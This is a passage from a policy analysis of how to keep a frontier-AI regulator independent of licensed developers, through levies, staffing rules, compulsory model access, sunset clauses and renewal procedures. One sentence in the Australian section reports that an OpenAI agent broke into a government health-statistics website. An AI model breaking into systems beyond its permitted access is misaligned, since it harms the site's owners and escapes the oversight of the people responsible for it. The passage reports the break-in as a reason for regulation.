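|---|---|---|---|
| Levy set by law and paid to the treasury | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-year budget | Partly | Indirectly, since tests take planning | No |
| Cooling-off period before joining a licensee | No | No, and it may put off recruits | Partly |
| Recusal | No | No, since it removes an expert | Yes, in that case |
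| Competitive pay | Yes, if permanent staff replace secondees | Yes | Partly |
| Public computers | Yes | A little | No |
| Several AI suppliers | Yes | A little | No |
| Legal right to model access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate agency for safety | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |

Partly reducing the replacement cost can bring little benefit. In the earlier calculation, tests that relied on Tarn's help caught half of the unsafe developers, and losing Tarn cost the regulator 15. If the government cut that cost to 7.5, the regulator would still renew every developer that passed, and the average cost per decision would fall only from 12.5 to 11.75. If it instead raised the share of unsafe developers caught from 50% to 65%, halfway to the figure for independent tests, the average would fall to 10.25. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. Each improvement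 in the tests catches a few more unsafe developers, while a lower replacement cost stops no more of them until it is low enough to change a decision. This strengthens the earlier case for spending first on the regulator's own tests and the model access they need.

### Money

A compulsory levy protects the regulator best if the treasury collects the money and pays the regulator a fixed budget, however much the levy raises. The treasury then bears the loss if Tarn stops paying. In the American nuclear power industry, the other licensees bear most of the loss when one stops paying.

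The legislature has to decide what to charge for. A levy on revenue takes little from new companies but misses models that a developer uses only internally. A charge on training compute would cover those models, but a developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less compute would pay less. Combining the two, with a minimum payment for every licensee, would close most of these gaps.

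A wider base would also help. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies, data centre operators and the largest cloud companies. Revenue of $4 billion would yield $100 million a year, a little more than AISI's annual budget. The Academy wants the money for public computing, not regulation. But if dozens of companies paid, Tarn's departure would cost even the treasury little, and ministers would have less reason to pressure the regulator.

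A multi-year budget should run past the most important licence renewals. If Tarn's licence and the regulator's budget both ended in the same year, Tarn could lobby the legislature for cuts while the regulator was deciding whether to renew its licence. But no legislature can bind its successors. In 2010 Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau permanent funding from the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't need annual appropriations. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024, and a year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. The original maximum had lasted about fifteen years, which is much better than an annual budget, but a developer with friends in Congress could eventually get an AI regulator's funding cut too.

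### People

Cooling-off rules make officials wait before joining a company they have regulated. In 2002 the official in charge of examining Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there, and Senate investigators later criticised how his agency had handled the bank's accounts for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Congress responded in 2004 with a one-year ban for senior examiners who had been responsible for a bank for at least two months of their last year in the job.

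A short ban doesn't reduce the temptation by much. In the earlier example, a job at Tarn was worth an extra $1.75 million to an official over five years. If she had to spend the first of those years elsewhere on her old salary, the job would still be worth an extra $1.4 million. The delay probably helps more by making the offer less reliable. Tarn could hardly put a promise of a job in writing, and once it had its licence, it would have little reason to keep that promise a year later.

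A long ban on working anywhere in the industry would be more effective, but it would put off the people a regulator most needs, such as researchers who want to spend three years in government and then return to a lab. It seems better to ban officials only from joining developers whose files they handled. With four developers, someone who had worked only on Tarn's licence could join any of the other three. The regulator could also pay people while they waited, which would cost $1.5 million a year for ten leavers on salaries of $150,000.

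Recusal rules cover people who move from the industry to the regulator. In 2010 the American offshore drilling regulator barred its inspectors from inspecting any company that had employed them in the previous two years, and required them to report friends and relatives who worked for the companies they inspected. An AI regulator could copy this rule, but it would also have to deal with shares, which can tie someone to a former employer for much longer than two years. American officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict can often defer the tax on the gain. Deferral helps less with shares in a private company, which may be hard to sell.

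Better pay makes a licensee's job offers less tempting and lets the regulator hire permanent staff instead of borrowing them. Congress has let the federal bank regulators and the SEC pay more than the normal civil service scale. Paying 100 AI specialists an extra $150,000 each would cost $15 million annually, which is about a sixth of AISI's budget but more than CAISI's whole budget.

### Computers and AI tools

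A regulator that stopped using Tarn's computers and rented from a cloud company might just swap one licensee for another. Google rents out computers and builds frontier models, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Under the American licensing scheme that ControlAI proposes, cloud companies would also need licences.

A regulator can avoid depending on a licensee's computers by using public ones. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips. A government could also require private data centres to reserve some capacity. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended considering this for large projects, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's summary of the committee's final report. The capacity would be for public-interest uses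 in general, so a regulator would need guaranteed access to it.

If the regulator uses two developers' models for office work, it can drop either one more easily, but both developers' systems get access to confidential files. An open-weight model running on government computers would be safer, because its developer couldn't see the queries or withdraw the regulator's copy. It might be less capable than the best closed models, which would be acceptable for sorting incident reports, but perhaps not for looking for flaws in a developer's code.

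### A legal right to test models

Public computers are of little use for testing a closed model that the developer won't share. The UK's AISI has relied on developers' promises of access since it began. Computer Weekly wrote in 2024 that a parliamentary committee was worried about reports that developers had not given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to in November 2023. The committee asked the government to name the models the institute had been unable to test, but could not make the developers hand them over.

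A law could set the terms of the regulator's access in advance. The developer might have to provide each model, including a version without safeguards, 60 days before release and at set points during training. The law could specify a minimum number of queries, give the developer's engineers a few days to answer questions, and forbid the developer from reading the regulator's queries except to investigate a security breach. If the developer was late, the release date would move back by the same number of days. This would be fairer than letting the regulator's deadline expire, as it would under OpenAI's proposal, because the party that caused the delay would be the one held up by it.

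The EU's right of access is narrower than this. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has asked for is insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The article doesn't provide for routine testing before every release. The Commission may fine a developer that refuses an evaluation up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

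A country's right of access also depends on what it can deny a developer that refuses. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Australia's parliamentary committee suggested making early access for security agencies a condition of training models in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A developer could avoid that condition by training elsewhere. A condition on selling in Australia would be harder to avoid, but a developer might give up a small market rather than comply.

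### Why compulsory supply differs from a gift

A regulator can take a licensee's resources without becoming dependent if the law fixes how much it gets and when. One proposal would have government inspectors oversee large training runs and would reserve a fixed fraction of each run's compute for their tests. The inspectors could pause a run if they thought the model was becoming dangerous, and the developer could appeal. Inspectors would need relevant experience but could have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer, so a former Tarn engineer could inspect Tarn's rivals but not Tarn.

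Suppose the fraction were 2% and Tarn spent $500 million on a training run. The inspectors would get $10 million of computing, about as much as CAISI's annual budget. If Tarn gave computing voluntarily instead, it could offer more in the year before renewal and less after an unwelcome report, so the gift would have some of the effects of a bribe even if everything were public. Tarn can't use the compulsory share this way, because it owes 2% however the inspectors behave. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the regulator gains nothing extra by hiding a bad result.

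The share also has little effect on replacement cost, provided the inspectors use it only on Tarn's own model. If Tarn loses its training licence, the inspectors lose the compute, but they no longer have a Tarn training run to inspect. If they had also used Tarn's compute to test other developers' models, refusing Tarn a licence would leave them without compute for those tests. The law should therefore restrict each developer's share to testing that developer's models and forbid the regulator from accepting more.

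Tarn would still run the computers. It could see what the inspectors were doing, schedule them at awkward times, or try to shrink their share by classifying part of the training as something else. A more efficient developer would also owe less compute even if its model was just as dangerous. It would help to guarantee the inspectors a minimum amount of compute and require the developer to let them choose their hours. But the most sensitive tests should run on computers the developer doesn't control, if it can transfer the model securely.

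### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations paper on an American AI regulator proposed dividing the work into specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, the infrastructure used for tests, and the evaluation of particular models. The companies would fund shared infrastructure that every evaluator could use, but not the specifications. Their money might go through MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI.

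The division is sensible because industry money does less harm when it funds infrastructure than when it funds specifications. Shared software for running tests keeps working after a company stops paying for it, and if the code is public, replacing the company's funding mostly means paying for maintenance.

Offshore drilling provides some evidence for keeping industry out of the specifications. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the American regulator had written many of the American Petroleum Institute's technical standards into its rules. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the institute was an unreliable source of safety standards because it was also the industry's main lobbyist.

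Infrastructure and specifications are hard to separate, though. Test software has to set how long a model may work, which tools it gets and how many attempts it can make. These settings can affect the results, even though they look like engineering details. Epoch's results with GPT-6 Astra, for example, changed when the spending limit went up. A consortium funded by developers could make models look safer just by choosing restrictive defaults. Whoever writes the specifications should therefore also set these limits.

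Public money wouldn't settle how to measure the risks, either. The same paper points out that benchmarks become too easy, results often lack a stated margin of error, and a certificate can be out of date once a model changes. Publicly funded specifications could also be bad, and their writers would still need to ask people at the labs what the models can do.

Evaluators who also decide whether to renew a developer's licence may be lenient because they need the developer's cooperation for the next test. A separate licensing office can be stricter, but it has to rely on other people's understanding of the evidence. British and Australian politicians have recently preferred a separate office.

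### The British proposal

In a report published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's expertise but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of any power to stop a deployment.

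The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause dangerous training and tests, prohibit a deployment or suspend a service. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would provide technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The committee has asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session.

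AISI would keep some advantages of its present position. Developers may talk more openly to researchers who can't fine them, and a research institute can more easily admit that it doesn't know something than an agency that has to defend its decisions in court. The regulator would also depend on AISI instead of a licensee, which is much safer because AISI will never apply for a licence.

But the separation would achieve little if AISI still relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. If Tarn cut off AISI's access, the regulator would lose its evidence too. The new regulator's legal powers to get access would therefore have to cover AISI's tests as well as the regulator's own.

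Others would prefer a single body. ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also calls for a single regulator, though for all AI, not only frontier models. An earlier government reportedly planned to make AISI an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. A single body would have fewer handovers and would keep the specialists close to the decision. But the same people would have to both stay on good terms with developers and punish them.

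The government has not adopted the committee's plan. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that AI needed oversight by independent experts (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). That could mean a regulator or something much weaker.

### The Australian plan

Australia's government has gone further, announcing on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for mandatory protections and create a regulator to enforce them. The announcement followed a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government website for health statistics. The government didn't learn of the break-in until September. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what frontier developers would have to do, including securing their systems, allowing independent evaluation of their models and reporting incidents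 quickly. The rules would form part of the Australian AI Standards, a wider framework that the government had already announced in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*.

As in the British proposal, separate bodies would enforce and advise. The regulator could impose what ministers called "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the expertise and, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, carry out the assessments. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which also promotes Australian industry. The regulator might therefore be independent of both the developers and the department, yet get its evidence from officials whose minister wants more AI investment.

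The institute's job has already grown. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes a body that advises existing regulators, which takes far fewer people than testing every frontier model. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the skilled people were in the government's plan. The parliamentary committee's final report recommends more money for the institute and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the labs. It also suggests that developers who train abroad could meet the same requirements through other countries' institutes. Australia would then not need a large testing staff, but it would depend on other governments.

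The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies had to report about possible unauthorised activity, although regulators could still investigate independently. This should make developers more willing to report, and it partly addresses Leitner and Yilmaz's worry that companies will stop looking for bad news. Under a licensing system, however, lawmakers would have to specify whether refusing to renew a licence counts as a penalty. If it does, a regulator deciding whether to renew Tarn's licence might have to ignore its worst incidents because Tarn had reported them properly.

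The Australian government has not settled the penalties or the definition of a frontier developer, and Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that it was still writing the bills. The plan does not yet license developers, so it involves no renewals.

### Dividing the Atomic Energy Commission

Governments have split regulators before, as with the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1954 both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Its safety staff relied on the reactor development division for much of their research, but the division's head, Milton Shaw, gave a new type of reactor priority over safety research on existing ones. Hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work, and that managers had discouraged them from saying so.

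Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC got its own research office, but most of the laboratories went to the other agency. Congress therefore required other federal agencies to provide the research services that the NRC requested, in return for payment. Supply was compulsory and on fixed terms, although the suppliers were government agencies and not licensees.

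The split did not change attitudes quickly. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The commission also thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This isn't very surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. Keeping that staff also preserved expertise that a completely new agency would have lacked.

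Leniency could also appear long afterwards. In late 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut by the end of December so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the NRC agreed to let it run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner money. The NRC didn't depend on anything the owner supplied, so separating their resources wouldn't have prevented this case.

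### Breaking up the Minerals Management Service

In offshore oil and gas, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) sold drilling leases, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and regulated safety. Its staff also had personal conflicts of interest. The Interior Department's inspector general found that an inspector in Louisiana had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

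The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. The next month Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), and by October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, revenue and safety. The presidential commission found that the MMS had put revenue ahead of safety, which was a good reason to split it. But the commission also found that the MMS had lacked money and technical training, which reorganisation could not provide.

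Later audits were discouraging. In January 2014, GAO found that the Interior Department still struggled to hire and keep oil and gas specialists, mainly because the industry paid more and government hiring was slow. GAO's 2016 report, *Interior's Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement Restructuring Has Not Addressed Long-Standing Oversight Deficiencies*, found that more than four years after opening, the safety bureau still relied on investigation and enforcement procedures that predated the disaster. GAO assessed how the bureau worked, not whether drilling had become safer. The bureau's effect on safety would be hard to isolate because new drilling rules arrived at the same time.

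Both break-ups removed a conflict within government, since an official responsible for safety no longer reported to someone who also had to promote reactors or raise revenue. Neither made the regulator much less reliant on the industry's knowledge. Australia's plan and the British committee's would instead separate enforcement from advice, so the American cases are only indirect evidence about them. Those cases do suggest that an AI regulator should get its specialists and budget on the first day, because it may otherwise spend years using its predecessor's methods.

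### The cost in expertise and speed

Separation makes expertise harder to get. A regulator that can't borrow Tarn's engineers may misunderstand Tarn's model, and two agencies may each need specialists when there are barely enough for one. These problems will be worst in small countries. A regulator could reduce them by sharing AISI's staff instead of hiring its own specialists. It could also ask Tarn's engineers for facts, as long as people outside Tarn can check the answers and Tarn's engineers don't evaluate them.

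The objection about speed is stronger, because a three-month delay could cost the developer in the earlier example about $500 million. But much of that delay comes from starting the review late. If inspectors see a model during training, they can prepare the dangerous-capability tests before it is finished, and the final review might take weeks rather than months. Relying on the company isn't always faster either, since the FAA had to ground the 737 MAX for 20 months after failures that delegation had helped to hide.

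A regulator could also match the degree of separation to the risk. It might accept a developer's own results for a minor update but require independent tests for a model with new abilities. Someone would have to decide which updates were minor, and developers would have an interest in having theirs classed that way, as Boeing did when it presented a new system as an addition to an old one.

### Licensed private regulators

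Some people think private organisations could be quicker and better informed. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have argued for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away the licence of any that did a poor job.

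*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and have political weaknesses. Californian legislators have considered a related idea, state-approved verification bodies.

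Private regulators could pay specialists market rates, and a president couldn't easily dismiss their managers. Ball points out that private regulators could also help developers share safety information that antitrust law might stop them from exchanging directly. A government that licensed several private regulators could shut down a bad one without leaving developers unregulated.

Developers could choose their regulator, as American banks do, and take their fees with them. This would be a bigger problem in frontier AI than in banking because there are so few developers. If four developers shared three private regulators, at least one regulator would have no more than one client. Withdrawing that client's certificate might then force the regulator to close. A larger market that included developers of ordinary AI products would help, but the frontier developers would probably still be the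 best-paying clients.

The government could assign private regulators to developers, pay the regulators from the levy and move them to a different developer every few years. Tarn would then have no fees to withdraw. This arrangement would remove much of the competition for customers that Ball values, although private bodies could still compete for government contracts by finding flaws that others had missed. Letting a private body grant Tarn protection from lawsuits would need similar care, because Tarn would have one more reason to keep that body happy, and people harmed by customers' misuse of its models would lose one way of holding Tarn to account.

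## Sunset clauses and rules for renewal

Separating a regulator from the firms it licenses takes years, and a new agency will probably accept some help from developers in the meantime. A sunset clause can stop that help from becoming permanent by ending the arrangement on a set date unless somebody renews it. Legislators also attach sunset clauses to licences and to regulators' own powers, where the effects are quite different.

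### What a sunset clause can end

| What lapses | Who has to seek renewal | Who loses if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The licence | The developer | The developer and its customers |
| The regulator's powers or fees | The regulator | The regulator and the people it protects |
| The arrangement for supplying the regulator | Officials who want to keep it | The regulator, on a date it can plan for |

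A licence that expires pushes the developer to comply, though less strongly if the incumbent's advantage makes it hard to believe the regulator would refuse renewal. If the regulator's own powers expire, it must seek renewal itself. In July 2023 Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapse, and the cyber-security agency CISA lost its authority to inspect more than 3,000 high-risk sites. The industry's main trade association had supported renewal, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and two years later Congress still hadn't restored the programme.

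Firms can also profit from a lapse. When the Federal Aviation Administration's funding law lapsed for two weeks in 2011, the agency sent nearly 4,000 employees home and couldn't collect ticket taxes. Most airlines raised their fares by about the amount of the tax and kept the money.

A sunset clause on supply addresses the regulator's dependence directly. Suppose the regulator could use computing power from Tarn, the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples, for two years, and could extend the deal only once, after publishing what it had done to find a replacement. Officials would then have to face the problem while it was still fairly small. The deal should end well before Tarn's licence does, so that officials aren't asking Tarn for computing power while judging its renewal application. ICANN, by contrast, gave Verisign's two contracts the same end date. The clause doesn't fund a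 replacement, however, and a regulator that had to stop testing because its computing deal had lapsed would be worse off than before.

### How the FDA renews its fees

The American programme of fees on drug companies is the best test of a sunset clause on a regulator's powers. Congress created it in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), after years of complaints that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved drugs too slowly. Companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval and annual fees for approved drugs. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million. In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. For most new drugs, that period starts after a two-month initial check.

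Reviews did become much faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average review time at more than 29 months in 1992 and the current median at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, gives the programme all the credit, but few people dispute that the extra reviewers helped.

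The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Before each expiry, the agency negotiates new goals with the industry, consults patient groups and others, and sends the result to Congress. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the resulting bill "must pass" because so much of the agency's work depends on the money.

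The deadline affects the FDA's own staff first, because the agency generally has to give employees 60 days' notice of layoffs and so has to consider dismissals before Congress has acted. *Gottlieb* (Mezher, 2017) reported that the FDA had expected to send notices to thousands of people by 1 August that year, until its commissioner decided to wait. In 2022 a later commissioner, Robert Califf, sought "reasonable assurance" from Congress that it would act in time, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work on regulation. According to Foley & Lardner's *FDA User Fee Programs*, he thought the agency had enough money for at least a month after the deadline. Congress renewed the fees in a stopgap budget bill, and RAPS reported that legislators had removed other reforms that some members had tried to attach.

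The industry has an advantage because every five years the FDA has to agree on its working methods with the companies it regulates, while its employees' jobs depend on a renewal bill passing. The industry hasn't used the expiry date to threaten the FDA with a lapse. The Chamber wants Congress to renew the fees well before they expire, since slow reviews would hurt companies too. Under a permanent levy, the FDA could still consult companies about its methods, but it wouldn't need a deal with them by a particular day.

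The current authority expires on 30 September 2027. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 meetings with industry about the latest renewal between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other stakeholders. These counts somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, because the industry talks were split among six specialised groups. But the other stakeholders also seem to have had less chance to shape the result. According to minutes from the FDA (2026), consumer groups heard an overview of the proposed agreement at their April meeting and raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. In May, patient and consumer groups asked whether the agency would publish the changes it wanted in the law as well as its commitment letter, and the FDA agreed only to consider doing so.

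The draft letter, which the agency published in August 2026, keeps the existing goals for reviewing new drugs, RAPS reported. During the talks, the industry had proposed ways to help applications succeed in the first round of review. *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026) describes a new programme in the letter with much the same aim. The letter also commits the FDA to giving updates on staffing after "high attrition", and it would halve an application fee for a company that had run an early trial in the United States. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

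None of this amounts to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Patients also benefit when a good drug is approved on the first attempt, and a consultant told BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee "does not buy yes". But the industry does get a large say in what the agency promises to do well, and many of those promises concern speed.

### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

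Daniel Carpenter, who devised the strict test for capture, also studied what the FDA's deadlines did. With two colleagues he reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA objected to the data, and he published corrections. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures for drugs that the FDA later withdrew or gave a "black box", its most serious warning:

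| Version | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, enough to matter with numbers this small. An FDA official also said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, but Carpenter's team put only 28% of its drugs in that group.

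Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a longer record of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and showed convincingly that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, just before its deadline, as in the fourth. For standard drugs, the likelihood of approval peaked in the twelfth month at first, then in the tenth once the deadline moved to ten months.

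Their evidence on safety covers 337 drugs from after 1992. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and about 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which could explain part of the difference, though the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably at least as difficult. Carpenter and his colleagues suspect that reviewers under pressure had too little time to discuss warnings and labels with outside experts. They also point out that missing the deadlines could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

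In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the data after correcting what they considered errors and adding other factors that might affect safety. The link was then neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had a stake in the answer, as did Carpenter, who had his own finding to defend. Deadlines seem to bunch decisions together and may lead to worse ones, but the size of any harm is unknown.

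Faster review may have been worthwhile even if deadlines did some harm. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years, even on the extreme assumptions that the programme caused every withdrawal and that those drugs helped nobody. On these figures, the net gain was at least 84,000 years. However, the estimated loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and the gain came from the extra reviewers as well as the deadlines. Congress could have paid for those reviewers without making the FDA renegotiate every five years.

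The speed argument has some merit for AI, since people lose out when a useful model arrives late. But the FDA has months to review each drug, while Hassabis's proposal allows up to 30 days for each model. A drug's harm usually appears patient by patient, so the FDA can add a warning or withdraw the drug, but a developer may not be able to undo the harm from a stolen or badly misused model.

### State sunset reviews

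Many American states have passed sunset laws, which typically close a whole agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it after a review. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. The reviews took a lot of work, and about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990.

Texas has one of the most active sunset review systems. Since the late 1970s, its reviews have led the legislature to abolish about 40 agencies and to merge or transfer about 50 more. Many of these agencies were small, but the reviews also changed how surviving agencies worked.

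Sunset clauses have done much less to end licensing itself. In "The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States" (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Stigler's theory would predict this, since barbers care far more than their customers do about whether the barbers' board survives.

Sunset dates have also given politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor held up a bill to extend several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on unrelated measures. Two years later the legislature failed to renew the plumbing board, and the governor kept it open with emergency powers he still held because of an earlier hurricane.

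The state reviews cover agencies, not individual firms' licences, so they are poor evidence on whether an AI regulator would refuse to renew a licence. They are better evidence on sunset clauses for the regulator's own powers. A legislature could get most of the benefit of such a clause by scheduling a public review every five years and keeping the powers and the levy in force if the legislature took no action.

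### What happens if nobody decides

A renewal rule has to specify what happens if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. Automatic approval is the most dangerous default. Under the American drug law of 1938, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who began reviewing thalidomide for the FDA in 1960, kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. A reviewer who needed the company's help could have let the drug through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the FDA had to explicitly approve a drug before it could be sold.

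Automatic expiry harms the developer and its customers when the regulator is slow. Letting the old licence continue is less harmful to them, but the extension can last for years. The licence for the Indian Point 2 reactor near New York ended in 2013. Its owner had applied for renewal early enough to keep operating, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't renew the licence until 2018.

A single six-month extension would be a reasonable compromise for frontier AI. During the extension, Tarn could keep serving existing models but couldn't start a larger training run or release a more capable model. If the regulator still hadn't decided by the end, an independent panel would take over the decision, with a fixed deadline. If the panel also missed its deadline, the licence would end and an orderly wind-down would begin. These limits could cost Tarn a lot, so the panel should be able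 to lift some of them where Tarn had cooperated and the regulator had caused the delay.

### Who has to prove what, and to whom

Tarn should have to show that it still qualifies. In the earlier calculation, about 5% of developers that passed independent tests were unsafe, compared with 11% of those that passed tests relying on Tarn's help. If the law required Tarn to show that its chance of being unsafe was no higher than 5%, it would qualify after passing independent tests but not after passing the weaker ones. Tarn would then have a reason to give testers the version of its model without safeguards, because poor evidence would count against it.

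If the regulator had to prove that Tarn was unsafe, poor evidence would help Tarn instead. But nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, and requiring developers to prove safety would ban all of them if no available test could meet the standard. In practice, the law might list the evidence an applicant must provide and let the regulator count anything missing against the applicant.

Officials who run the regulator's computers or budget shouldn't decide on renewal, since they would have to cope without Tarn's help if it ended. A five-member panel with fixed terms could hear the inspectors' evidence and publish its reasons. Ministers could decide instead, which would be more democratic, but they might want Tarn's investment or fear its lobbying. If the law let them overrule the panel, it should require them to do so publicly.

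The law can also limit the panel's discretion. American banking law requires supervisors to take particular steps, up to closing a bank, when its capital falls below set levels. An AI law could rule out ordinary renewal after, say, three late incident reports, unless the panel explained why the case was different. Such triggers work only if someone reports the facts honestly. In 2008, a few months before the lender IndyMac failed, an official at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also supervised Washington Mutual, let IndyMac backdate $18 million of new capital, which kept it above one of these thresholds.

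### How early to start

The renewal process for American cable franchises can begin three years before expiry, and the NRC generally wants reactor owners to apply five years ahead if they want the old licence to continue during the review. An AI regulator needs less time, but it has to replace anything Tarn supplies. If that takes 18 months, a five-year licence might follow this timetable:

| Months before expiry | Step |
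|---|---|
| 36 | The regulator starts replacing Tarn's computing power |
| 18 | Tarn's supply ends, and Tarn applies for renewal |
| 9 | The panel decides |
| 9 to 0 | Tarn can appeal, and customers prepare to move if it has lost |

With a new model every six months, an application filed 18 months ahead would describe a model three generations old by the expiry date. Tarn would therefore have to update the application with each release, and the panel should rely on tests from the last few months before its decision. Early in the review, the panel could concentrate on what changes more slowly, such as security and incident reporting.

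### Keeping the service running after a refusal

A regulator can't credibly threaten to refuse renewal if a refusal would cut off service to hospitals and banks overnight. A government can avoid this problem by having a replacement operator ready, as Britain did for its railways. In 2021 ministers declined to extend the contract of the company running Southeastern trains, after finding that it had not declared more than £25 million owed to taxpayers. The state-owned operator of last resort, which was already in place, took over within weeks with the same trains and mostly the same staff.

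The power to put a temporary manager in charge of a firm's service is called a step-in power. An administrator who stepped in at Tarn would need:

- access to the model's weights and the software that runs it
- cloud contracts that stay in force when the licence ends
- enough engineers whom Tarn has already promised to pay if they stay
- money for at least the first few months

The administrator would serve existing models and train no new ones. Copying the weights to a government computer in advance might make the transfer easier, but it would give thieves another target. Having the administrator take control of Tarn's own systems, and rehearse doing so every year, may be better.

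Customers could also move to a rival. When more than 20 British energy suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022, the regulator transferred most of their customers to other companies. Bulb, with about 1.6 million customers, was too large for this, so an administrator ran it with government loans until a competitor bought it. AI customers might find the move harder, because a bank that has built its software around Tarn's model would have to test everything again. The rivals would also need more chips, though they might be able to rent Tarn's.

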